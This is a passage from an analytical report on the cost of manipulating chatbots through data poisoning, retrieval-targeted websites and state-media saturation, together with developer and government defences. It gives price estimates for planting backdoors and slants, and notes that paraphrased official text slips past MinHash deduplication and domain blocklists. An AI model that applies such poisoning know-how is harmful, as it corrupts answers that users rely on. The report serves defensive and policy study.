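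The largest contract went to Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who was Donald Trump's campaign manager for most of the 2020 race. Sludge (2025) reported that the firm registered on 18 September 2025 for $6 million of work through the end of the year. In its agreement, the firm promised "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). Parscale confirmed this aim to the Washington Examiner, whose *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* counted at least 11 websites. He said that the firm was correcting false claims and had disclosed everything. The U.S. Department of Justice's register shows that the firm submitted new material for Israel every few days in the summer of 2026.

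Chatbots were only part of the job. Ynet, citing *Time*, reports that the firm agreed to produce 100 original pieces a month for $1.5 million, mostly for young people on video platforms, social media and podcasts. That is $15,000 a piece, but the fee also covered advertising and other work. The contract required at least 50 million impressions a month, counting one each time an item appears on somebody's screen. If the whole fee had gone on impressions, each would have cost 3 cents.

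*How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a December update raised the total to $9 million, and the Washington Examiner reports that $3 million of this was for advertising. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed an agreement for $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total. The filing describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, labels every monthly payment "Digital Advertising" and does not list chatbot work separately. The Quincy Institute puts the whole contract at $46.5 million, which equals the $31.5 million plus an earlier $15 million.

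That earlier money is the best clue to how much was spent on chatbots. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) found that Parscale's firm received over $15 million. The firm passed $6 million to a company that holds text-message conversations with Americans, and just under $5 million to a firm that did media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. More than $500,000 went on advertisements from a conservative media group where Parscale is an executive. Even if all the money not spent on text messages had gone on chatbots, the total would be only around $9 million, and the true figure is probably much lower. But the categories overlap, since the text messages often linked to websites also meant to influence chatbots.

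Some headlines give much larger figures. The title of Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* presents the money as the price of turning ChatGPT into a public diplomacy tool. That sum is about as much as Israel's entire public diplomacy budget for 2025, which The Intercept gives as $150 million. The budget rose to $730 million in 2026, and it pays for many things besides chatbots.

It is unclear what Israel got for its money. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the firm's websites. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" with popular AI systems but declined to provide data. The Quincy Institute says the effort is working, citing disinformation experts who reviewed the news outlet Drop Site's analysis of chatbot answers and training data. Ynet's Hebrew edition reported in August 2026 that even officials admit Israel has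 invested millions with unimpressive results so far.

These accounts can all be partly right, because they come from different months and a chatbot may learn from a page in training without ever citing it. A contractor's prices show what a client hopes to buy, but they are not evidence of what it costs to change a chatbot's answer, particularly when the contractor keeps its results private.

There is somewhat better evidence that the cheaper campaign worked. According to Calcalist, Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the supposed institute's reports in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. Nearly all of the reports' titles are questions that somebody might ask a chatbot. Calcalist points out that this kind of campaign influences what chatbots retrieve rather than retraining them. It needs only a page that the search tool ranks highly enough for the question, so corpus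 share and inclusion probability don't matter. That may be why a $100,000 campaign had visible results while a contract worth many times more left reporters searching for citations.

### Who pays the full price

The totals for the four cases are full costs, which an outsider starting from nothing would pay. A government with its own press needs to consider only the marginal cost, the extra money it spends to influence models. If its newspapers have already written an article for their readers and put it online for free, that article can enter a corpus at no extra cost.

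Suppose a state news agency spends $50 million a year on 500,000 articles, or $100 each. If 5 percent of them end up in a training corpus, the agency has spent $2,000 per included article. But it would have spent the money anyway, so its influence on models is a by-product. Waight and colleagues think Chinese state media came to affect commercial chatbots in this way.

The government may then decide to do more, which would also be cheap. At the assumed price, having a model translate 100,000 existing articles would cost about $3,400. The staff, websites and reputation as a news source already exist.

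An independent newspaper could make its articles just as easy for a crawler to collect, but only by giving them away. If the paper depends on subscriptions, the marginal cost of staying in the corpus is the income it loses.

Machine writing has reduced one of the state's advantages, because a private group no longer needs a newsroom to produce text in bulk. Waight and colleagues found official wording in 3.1 million Chinese documents in the CulturaX dataset. If 5 percent of its pages were included, a private group would have to publish 62 million pages to plant as many, which would cost about $8 million for writing and placement. Some companies could afford that. But 62 million pages is about ten times what the whole Pravda network published in 2025, and the Chinese documents had accumulated over years on sites that nobody would think to block.

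Other people also repeated much of the Chinese text for free. A private group can't require newspapers to reprint its articles or get schoolchildren to learn its slogans, so it would have to arrange and pay for nearly every repetition itself.

By this reasoning, the cost depends more on whether the buyer already controls the press in the language it wants to influence than on whether the buyer is a government. Israel is a rich state with a large public diplomacy budget, but it has no captive newspapers in American English and faces an enormous amount of competing text about Gaza, so it has to hire contractors at roughly the full price. A much poorer government that controls its own press and only wants to influence answers in its own language may pay nothing.

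Some actors also risk more from exposure than others. A company with a one in ten chance of losing $10 million in sales and legal costs should add $1 million to its estimate. That is more than the total for any of the four cases but the contested subject, and it may be what deters most legitimate businesses. A party newspaper that publishes the party line has nothing to expose. Criminals may have no reputation to lose, and a backdoor is hard to trace to whoever planted it.

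Legal disclosure need not reduce a site's influence much either. Parscale's websites carry a notice that they are published on behalf of Israel, but The Intercept observes that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, click through to the site and scroll to the bottom of the page to see it. However, if journalists name a site, an AI company can stop its chatbot from retrieving it, and the buyer then loses most of what it spent on that site.

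### What the money buys

A backdoor would do little to change what people think, because ordinary users never type the trigger. The $126,000 also pays only for gibberish, the simplest behaviour that researchers have planted. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, it took about 500,000 short documents to plant a trigger that reliably made an agent run an attacker's command. That many would cost around $40 million at the inclusion rate for comments. There may be a cheap and damaging backdoor somewhere between these two, but nobody has shown how many documents it would take in a model of the size companies now sell.

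A broad slant reaches ordinary users without a trigger, but the effect may be small. Graf and colleagues' experiment on company preferences gives a rough idea of the price. In their largest model, about 520,000 planted tokens left a shift of 2.3 points after post-training. In comments of 50 tokens, that much text is 10,400 surviving comments, or 8 million attempts, at a cost of roughly $800,000. A hundred times as much planted text would cost about $80 million, and the shift after post-training was only 2.6 points. The extra 0.3 points are well within the test's margin of error, so the additional $79 million might have bought nothing. (More varied text could have done better.)

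Text in a corpus can keep affecting models long after its publisher has stopped paying. The planted pages stay in the archive, where the developer of the next model may collect them again at no cost to whoever wrote them, though they then have new filters to get through. The effect on any one model may not last, because further clean training can weaken a backdoor and companies replace their models often. DFRLab calls a successful attempt a "permanent compromise" of an AI tool, which is therefore too strong.

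Text meant for retrieval takes effect sooner than text meant for training, but it also stops working sooner, so somebody has to keep paying to keep it visible. But the buyer can check the same day whether a chatbot cites the page. A buyer who aims at training may wait a year for the next model and still be unable to tell whether the planted text changed its answers.

The cost estimate should include that uncertainty. If a campaign has a one in five chance of affecting its target model, the expected cost of a success is five times the campaign's total cost. In practice, attempts fail together. A developer may change one filter and remove all of them, or a site's design may hide all of its text from crawlers, as happened to Glassbridge. If each of the 192,000 attempts in the backdoor case succeeded or failed independently, the number of surviving documents would usually be within about 30 of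 250, but shared failures make it less predictable.

The cheapest campaign is also not necessarily the most cost-effective, because few people may ask about its subject. For someone who wants to influence the public, a better measure is

cost per changed answer = total cost ÷ (questions asked × share of answers changed)

AI companies do not publish how many questions people ask on each subject, so the question counts below are invented. The shares of answers changed are also invented, though the 2 percent for the contested subject is close to the company preference that remained after post-training in Graf and colleagues' work.

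| Aim | Total cost | Questions asked | Answers changed | Cost per changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim on an obscure subject | $101,000 | 1,000 | 50% | about $200 |
| Contested subject in a major language | $1.4 million | 10 million | 2% | about $7 |
| One country's politics in its own language, full cost | $113,000 | 100,000 | 10% | about $11 |
| The same, for a state that already publishes the text | almost nothing | 100,000 | 10% | almost nothing |

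Of the three campaigns that pay the full cost, the false claim has the lowest total cost but the highest cost per changed answer. It could still be worth the money if someone influential asks, such as a journalist or an official who then repeats the claim. The contested subject seems cheap per changed answer only because so many people ask about it. That estimate assumes the campaign changes one answer in 50. At one in 5,000, each changed answer would cost about $700, and no evidence from commercial models shows which rate is closer. The state that already publishes the text does not need to know the rate in advance, because any answers it changes cost it nothing extra.

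## Whether developers can keep planted text out

A developer can't make state news more expensive to produce, but can choose not to train on it. How well that works depends on which strategy the developer faces.

Backdoor documents are rare but contain unusual text. In the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 of them made up about one token in 600,000, so nobody would find one by reading samples. But each contained an invented trigger and a run of random tokens, which software can look for. With saturation, examples are easy to find. Waight and colleagues found official wording in 3.1 million Chinese documents. But each one looks like ordinary journalism or an ordinary web page, so a filter that rejects strange text would miss it.

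A defence against one strategy can even help the other. For example, a developer that trusted a claim only if many separate websites repeated it would block a single planted page, but would favour a government that had spread its wording across thousands of sites.

### Removing near-copies

Most developers already remove near-duplicates. The standard method for large corpora is called MinHash, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a paper on a corpus of European Portuguese. The version in *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper that introduced the FineWeb-2 corpus, breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. It then makes 112 picks from those runs, using rules that are effectively random but the same for every document, and sorts the picks into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as near-copies if all eight picks agree in at least one group. If s is the fraction of their runs that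 two documents share, then

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The method has a 92 percent chance of catching duplicates that overlap by 80 percent, a 5 percent chance at 50 percent overlap, and about a one in 28,000 chance at 20 percent. It therefore catches newspapers that print a script word for word, but almost never a company website with one paragraph of official prose. Most of the matches that Waight and colleagues found were of the second kind, in a corpus whose developers had already removed duplicates. When Graf and colleagues added a duplicate filter to their tests, just as many planted comments survived, presumably because the pages around them differed.

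Removing duplicates discards a lot of text. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, reports that deduplication cut a French web corpus from 3.5 trillion tokens to 822 billion. Most of the discarded text was repetition, so presumably much less information was lost.

Some developers then restore part of the repetition. FineWeb-2's developers noticed that documents with a moderate number of copies passed their quality filters more often than documents with no copies or very many. They therefore keep one copy of each document, record how many there were, and suggest training up to ten times on documents whose copy counts fall in the range that passed most often. They call this rehydration, and the *Gaperon* team used their repetition weights for its English data. An earlier scheme repeated a document five times if it had between 5 and 100 copies. Under that rule, a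 scripted article printed in a dozen newspapers would be reduced to one copy and then repeated five times.

A developer's records of the duplicates it has removed contain most of the information it needs to recognise scripted news, which many papers print on the same day. The developer could then choose not to repeat that text in training.

### Tracing text to its source

Checking a document's web address against a list takes very little computing, less than any other way of judging the document by its source. Li and colleagues have published a list of 1,183 addresses of state-owned and state-funded outlets. Such a list works well for the Pravda network's own sites but badly for official wording in Chinese, most of which is on sites that no such list would include.

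Russian propaganda is just as scattered across websites. For *SWARM* (2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Kremlin narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked results because such results also appeared on mainstream sites. The study covered search results, not training documents, but a crawler collects the same kinds of page.

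The alternative is to have software read the text. The best language model in the *SWARM* tests scored 0.73 on a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that support a narrative, and recall is the share of supporting documents that the model flags. A score of 0.73 could mean that the model misses 27 percent of the supporting documents and that 27 percent of the documents it flags do not support the narrative. Classifiers trained for the task scored only about 0.5. Smaller language models flagged too many documents because they failed to distinguish discussing a narrative from agreeing with it.

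False alarms would be a bigger problem in a corpus, where propaganda is probably rarer than in search results chosen for such a study. Suppose a classifier catches 73 percent of propaganda and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. From 10,000 pages about the war in Ukraine, 200 of them propaganda, it would remove 146 propaganda pages and 490 others. Many of those 490 would probably be articles debunking the propaganda, since they discuss the same claims.

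### Comments, snapshots and hashes

Other defences deal with people who add text to pages they don't own. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should treat readers' comments separately, and either drop them or filter them more strictly. This would block the route they estimated at 0.13 percent, but it wouldn't stop publishers from planting text on their own sites. It would also remove honest comments, which may include some of the few criticisms of official news in a tightly controlled country. The software would have to recognise forums too, because users' posts are their main content.

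Websites could help by requiring accounts or limiting how often one person can post. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2 percent of the pages with comments in their sample ran on WordPress, a publishing system, so changing its default settings could protect a large part of the web. But this would inconvenience site owners for a benefit that would go largely to AI companies.

They also propose comparing snapshots of a page over time. If new user text appears between two crawls, the developer can treat the page as riskier. This requires storing old crawls and matching pages between them, and most of the new comments it flags will be harmless. The method doesn't work for pages the developer has crawled only once, or for state news, since any news site adds articles every day.

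Wikipedia can wait before it archives an edit. Editors of the English edition undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day, so a day's delay would keep most vandalism out of the copies that developers train on. Smaller editions have fewer people checking edits.

Hashes help protect image collections from tampering and take little computing power, but they are no use against saturation, because a state newspaper's article doesn't change between the day it appears and the day the crawler saves it.

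### Capping one side or adding to the other

A developer could limit how much of the text on a subject comes from one origin. If other sources supply c documents and the limit is a share q, the developer can keep

k = qc / (1 − q)

documents from that origin. With 40 independent articles on a protest and a limit of 30 percent, it would keep 17 official ones. With 10 independent articles it would keep 4, and with none it would have to delete everything, leaving a model that knows nothing about the protest. The limit is therefore hardest to use in data voids, where one-sided text does the most harm.

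A cap on each website would also miss most official Chinese wording, for the same reason that a blocklist does. The developer could instead count all pages that share long passages as one origin, even if they are on different websites. That would catch official prose on a machine manufacturer's site, but it would also catch vaccination schedules, which health ministries have good reason to repeat in nearly identical words.

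A developer could add independent text instead of deleting anything. But many independent publishers now block crawlers, so the developer would probably have to pay for their articles, and in some languages few such articles exist.

A developer could also train on the independent articles more than once. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model covering 34 European languages, for which the Latvian company Tilde repeated text in the scarcer languages up to 2.5 times to make up for the lack of data. If 60 official articles competed with 10 independent ones, repeating only the independent ones 2.5 times would lower the official share from 86 to 71 percent. But repeating all the text in a language, as Tilde did, leaves each side's share unchanged and shows the model every official article more often.

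### What filtering costs

The best measurements of the resources filtering takes come from a different problem, dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data in two stages to produce models that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons. They first selected the documents that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which made up 8.42 percent of the pretraining corpus. They then ran a small classifier on only those documents to determine which to remove.

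The classifier used about 0.83 percent as much computation as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while training computation also depends on the size of the model. With the same text, the percentage would fall to about 0.08 for a model ten times larger and rise to about 8 for one a tenth of the size.

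Filtering worked for biology. Even when the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, they saw no decline in the model's other abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material.

Preparing the data probably costs more than the computing. The classifier was trained on 198,184 examples, some labelled by experts. The term list came from documents in an existing biology benchmark, whose creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. A political filter would need examples in every language it covered, from people who know the local politics.

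Filtering might also work less well. Other teams have found that removing toxic text sometimes makes models easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, filtering should do more against a single false claim, such as a hoax about a dead F-16 instructor, than against saturation that gives a model a warm tone towards a government. The Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since scripted news slanted the answers more than other Chinese web text did.

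Filtering the corpus also does nothing about retrieval. The filtered biology models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt.

### How a developer would detect saturation

A developer can adapt the methods that Waight and colleagues used from outside, and apply them with much better access.

The developer would first need a reference collection of state media in each language. The one that Li and colleagues released covers 114 languages. Waight and colleagues could not release their articles in full because they don't own the copyright. The developer would then match phrases against its reference collection, with native speakers setting the cut-off for each language. It could search a sample instead of everything. Waight and colleagues used a 5 percent sample for one comparison, which was still more than nine million documents. The developer should break the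 result down by subject, because the overall rate can be low even when the rates for political terms are much higher.

Next, the developer can use the same phrase-completion test to check what the model has memorised. Waight and colleagues counted a phrase as memorised if less than 40 percent of the characters had to change to turn the model's answer into the real ending. They discarded dozens of phrases per model because the chatbots refused to complete them. A developer can avoid these refusals by testing its base model, which DFRLab also preferred because post-training hides what a model has absorbed. The test is most useful to a company that builds on somebody else's model and can't see the corpus, but it can miss text that the model saw only a few times.

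Developers can check whether planted text has affected a model's answers by asking it the same question in several languages, with questions about other countries as a control. This test would not detect a slant that is the same in every language, so developers should also compare the model with another one in a single language. When Waight and colleagues compared China's DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way, DeepSeek gave the answer more favourable to China on 99 percent of questions.

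Unlike an outsider, a developer can also train two small versions of its model, one with the matched documents and one without. Comparing them would show how much the documents contribute, although a large model might respond differently. The case that Waight and colleagues make about commercial models lacks this comparison.

### When all the answers agree

A company that finds a gap between its chatbot's answers in different languages can hide it without changing the training data. The chatbot could translate every Chinese question into English, answer in English and translate the answer back. Waight and colleagues warn that this, or extensive fine-tuning, would remove only "a visible symptom". The model would still have learned the official wording, which might reappear whenever the company, or somebody building on its model, skipped the translation step.

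Forced agreement also assumes that the English answer is right. Models already tend to give American vaccination schedules in other languages, and routing everything through English would probably make that worse. The company would also lose one of its ways to detect state media in its training data, because the gap between answers in different languages would stay near zero however much state media entered the next corpus.

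Correction in post-training has similar limits. It costs little and can greatly weaken a known backdoor, but someone has to know what to correct, and the correction may not last. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training can undo safeguards in models that anyone can download and modify. A small company that adapts such a model for its customers could remove the correction without noticing.

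DFRLab argues that once harmful text is in a model, the only fix is to retrain it from scratch. Post-training is sometimes enough, but it can also hide problems in the training data, so developers should run these tests on the base model as well as the finished chatbot.

### Who decides what counts as propaganda

Tilde filtered its training data by viewpoint. Bergmanis and colleagues first removed websites that spread Russian propaganda, drawing on bans by bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. They still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western text in the remaining data, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

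This took few resources and needed no list of individual claims. But it removed whole subjects, regardless of viewpoint. It would exclude a Russian exile's reporting on the war along with the Kremlin's, and a gay Russian's memoir as well. The resulting model may repeat less propaganda in Russian, but it has also learned less that could counter any propaganda it is given later. A Latvian company has understandable reasons to accept that drawback, and it said openly what it had done, but a government could use the same method to remove its critics' writing.

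Lists of outlets depend on political judgements too. Li and colleagues took theirs from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. In 2025 it moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The agency supplied about 9.2 million English pages in their data. A developer that removed controlled outlets would have kept those pages under the 2024 labels and deleted them a year later, although many of the articles were years old and had not changed.

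The effect on small languages depends on where the developer draws the line. The figures from Li and colleagues give the share of web pages that each rule would remove from FineWeb-2:

| Language | Removing all state-owned and state-funded outlets | Removing only government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
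| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |

The stricter rule would penalize Māori and Scottish Gaelic because they have public broadcasters. The narrower one still removes a tenth of the Uyghur text. Because of the new label, it would also treat Radio Free Asia, which the US government set up to broadcast what China's media leave out, the same way as the Chinese government's own outlets.

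Developers could probably spare 5 or 10 percent of the pages in most languages, but the loss would fall mainly on news and politics, where state outlets may supply most of the text. What remains can be very narrow. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70 percent of them more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

Deleting text by viewpoint looks like a poor general policy. It is easier to defend for covert networks such as Pravda, whose sites copy material available elsewhere and disguise what they are. For openly published state media, limiting repetition and adding other sources would do less damage than deleting it, although developers would still have to decide how much of each side is enough.

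### Large laboratories and small developers

Large companies can run their own crawlers, buy archives from newspapers and test every base model they train. Outsiders don't know how much of this they do to deal with state media. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had said they filter pretraining data for harmful content. None had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked that the filter worked. Such a filter may not cover propaganda.

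Smaller developers mostly start from corpora that other people have prepared. Tilde drew on CulturaX, FineWeb-2 and several others. It looked at the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and removed duplicates in most languages. Its English data was too large to deduplicate, so it relied on whatever the original developers had done. DFRLab expects small developers to filter less rigorously than large ones. Tilde is a partial exception, perhaps because it is a Latvian company with staff who read Russian and recognise the propaganda. A small team may know its own language better than a large laboratory does but have nobody who can judge text in its model's other 30 languages.

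Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their sources and filters also inform anyone who wants to get past them. Keeping these details secret denies attackers that help, but it also prevents outsiders from finding a flood the developer has missed or a political filter it has not mentioned. Waight and colleagues could measure official wording in CulturaX only because its developers had released the dataset.

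Small developers would benefit most from changes to the shared corpora. If the maintainers of FineWeb-2 or CulturaX labelled documents that match known state media, every team that trains on those corpora could decide whether to drop, limit or keep them. The labels would still depend on the maintainers' judgement about who counts as state media, but developers who disagreed could ignore them and use the text anyway, which they could not do if the maintainers had deleted it.

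## What governments can do

A government can treat direct poisoning as an attack. Somebody who scatters an invented trigger around the web to break a model wants to damage another person's product, and readers lose nothing if a developer or a court stops it. Existing law does not cover this well. Computer-crime laws are mostly about breaking into machines, and an attacker who puts a page on their own website has not broken into one. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning as an attack, but it makes developers responsible for protecting high-risk AI systems against it. That duty does not apply yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

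Corpus saturation is much harder to legislate against. A newspaper that prints articles supplied by its government and makes them free to read is publishing lawful text. Waight and colleagues think the influence on chatbots has so far been unintentional, so a law against deliberately manipulating models would miss the best-documented case.

Most of the available measures therefore work better against one strategy than the other:

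| Measure | Against volume | Against planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training sources | Partly, since large websites show up | Hardly, since a few hundred pages do not |
| Access for outside auditors | Yes | Yes, if the auditors know what to look for |
| Sanctions on covert networks | A little | A little, if anyone can identify the operator |
| Registration of paid influence | Paid campaigns only | Only if the people responsible obey the law |
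| Licensing and public funding of text | Yes | False claims, but not backdoors |

### What developers have to disclose

The EU has the most detailed disclosure rule. Providers that have put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content, and providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The rule is mainly meant to help copyright holders, but the Commission also hopes researchers will use the summaries to study models' limitations.

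The most useful item for finding state media is a list of the websites the company's own crawlers collected. The company must name the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content collected, though small companies can stop at 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A prolific state news site should be on that list, and anyone could check the list against Li and colleagues' 1,183 addresses in minutes.

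But the template leaves out most of what one would want to know next. Companies don't have to report how much text came from each site or the mix of sources, and they report the total amount of text only in three bands, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a small open model with 3 billion parameters and the largest commercial models all fall in that top band. Companies also don't have to disclose the pages a chatbot retrieves while answering or how they select data, including whether they filter out propaganda.

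The list of websites also has a large gap. It covers only what the company crawled itself, and a company that uses a public dataset, such as Common Crawl, just has to name the dataset. A developer could train on every Xinhua page in Common Crawl without mentioning Xinhua in its summary.

Companies were slow to comply. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summaries from the leading developers (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). They graded the five summaries they did find, and Apertus, a Swiss public model, scored highest, so a small team can evidently do the paperwork. The Commission could not penalise companies until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

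The prospect of fines seems to have produced more summaries, though not very informative ones. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39, with 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*), and it has since found 80 (*GPAI Training Transparency*). The lab notes that the list of large public datasets for GPT-5.5 describes only Common Crawl. Where the template asks for a list of domains, Google wrote that those for its Gemma 4 models included websites "across educational, government, legal, and research sectors", which could mean Norway's health ministry or China's State Council. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes data from unnamed third parties as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

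The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rule, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AI Accountability Lab says the office is investigating whether the summaries comply.

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers twelve topics, including the sources or owners of datasets, but does not require a list of websites. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. The law remains in force.

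Some critics think that longer lists would not help much. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a dataset's contents reveal little about why somebody chose it. For example, outsiders don't know how the companies' crawlers choose pages, and research on other crawlers suggests that they favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Open Future suspects in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the big developers all rely on essentially the same public text. If so, the lists would not help anyone choose between chatbots, but we could learn something about all of them from one careful study of the shared text.

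A law can sensibly demand only so much detail. California legislators have considered another bill, AB 412, that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they train on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that nobody could comply, because no usable list of copyrighted works exists, and that only the largest companies could afford to try.

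For flooding, a much simpler summary could state what share of the text in each language came from each of the largest websites, including text inside public datasets. Readers could then see whether state outlets supplied 1 percent or 30 percent of a model's Khmer training text. Companies would object that the mix of sources is a trade secret, and the figures would also be useful to somebody planning to plant text, but shares by language reveal much less than a list of documents. The summary would not reveal official wording on the websites of Chinese machine manufacturers, or help find 250 documents planted to create a backdoor.

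### Letting outsiders search the corpus

An auditor with access to the corpus could find both. According to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), the *Nature* researchers want companies to make their training data public. That is a lot to ask, given the copyright and privacy problems, but auditors don't need a copy of the data. They could supply a collection of state media, have the company run the matching and training comparisons described in the previous section, and inspect a sample of the results to check that it searched properly.

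The EU has some of the necessary powers. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under the AI Act, it can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluations. However, these evaluations are for checking compliance with the act or investigating "systemic risks". The act's preamble lists harm to democratic processes among those risks, but it is debatable whether a warmer tone towards Beijing in Chinese-language answers would qualify.

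Staffing is a more immediate problem. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it also has to deal with the risk of models hacking into other companies. It probably has no Turkmen speaker available to check training data. Under a different law, the Digital Services Act, approved academics can already request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. Extending that arrangement to training corpora would bring in people who know the languages, and it would leave the political judgements to several competing research teams instead of one government office.

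Even good auditors could miss a backdoor whose trigger looks like ordinary text, such as a file path.

### Sanctions and registers

Sanctions let a government act against a covert network without judging each article. On 15 July 2025, the EU sanctioned nine people and six organisations over Russian disinformation and interference, according to Agence Europe's *EU sanctions 9 persons and 6 entities responsible for destabilising actions*. *Russian hybrid threats*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), names a web company called Tigerweb and its owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, had traced the Pravda network to Tigerweb in 2024. The EU froze any assets Tigerweb and Shevchenko had in Europe and barred Europeans from paying them.

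The sanctions make it harder for the Pravda network to buy European hosting or advertising, and they give AI companies an official reason to drop its sites. They do not take the sites offline. Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from Pravda's English site in November 2025, four months after the sanctions. The same round covered the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and chatbots still sometimes supported its claims in the Demos test.

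Sanctioning a publisher also doesn't make it illegal to copy its text. In March 2022, the EU went further and banned companies from distributing content from RT and Sputnik. It is unclear whether training a model on RT articles, or letting a chatbot quote them, breaks that ban. A ruling that it does would affect nearly every developer, since FineWeb alone has millions of pages from Russian state media.

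Registration is milder than a ban because it only requires people to say who pays them. Journalists could find Israel's contracts for influencing chatbots because of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act. Britain began a similar scheme in July 2025, with stricter requirements for anyone working for Russia or Iran.

These laws suit paid campaigns by contractors. They do little about a government that publishes from home, or about an operation that plants documents in secret, which would not register. Even a state outlet that registers, as the American arm of China's state broadcaster CGTN did in 2019, can go on publishing as before. Enforcement also weakened in February 2025, when the US attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage.

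A register could be more useful to developers if it listed the web addresses that each contractor runs, in a form that software can read. A developer could then give those sites less weight in training, or have its chatbot name the sponsor when it cites them. Naming the sponsor would restore the label that readers of the original page could see. In either case, the government would not be deciding what a model may learn.

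### When propaganda is free and journalism is not

None of these measures stops state media from giving their pages away while independent newspapers charge readers, block crawlers or sue. EU copyright law makes the imbalance a little worse. It lets publishers opt out of text mining, and the template calls for an explanation of how AI companies respect those opt-outs. This is fair to publishers, but those that live on subscriptions have the most reason to opt out, so a developer that follows the law may end up with a larger share of state media in its training data.

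Licensing is the obvious remedy. In the earlier example of a protest, licensing the 30 missing independent articles would bring the government's share back down from 86 to 60 percent. To cancel that out, the government would have to add six articles for each one licensed. On the assumptions used for the cost estimates, an outsider pays $2.67 to get one document from its own site into a corpus, so six cost about $16. A licence at less than $16 an article would therefore cost the buyer less than it would cost a flooder to cancel out. (A government that already has a press would pay less than an outsider, and the estimate is only as good as its assumptions.)

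Private deals are unlikely to direct money to where it would help most. An AI company has much stronger commercial reasons to license a large English-language newspaper than a small Tajik one, and small developers may not be able to afford either. Mozilla Data Collective (2026) opened a marketplace in July where organisations can sell licences for their datasets. This should make it easier to find and negotiate with small suppliers, but those suppliers will still need willing buyers.

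Governments could instead create a statutory licence that lets any developer train on published articles for a set fee. This would keep independent text in the corpus and give small publishers some payment without their having to negotiate. But publishers would lose the right to refuse, which many of them value more than a fee set by officials. Governments would also have to decide whether the licence should cover payments to Xinhua. Developers would be subsidising the flooding if they paid Xinhua, but it would presumably go on giving its articles away if they didn't.

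### Paying for text that nobody else will write

A licence can only bring back articles that already exist, so in languages with few independent reporters, governments would also have to pay for new reporting, or for libraries and archives to turn existing books and newspapers into usable text.

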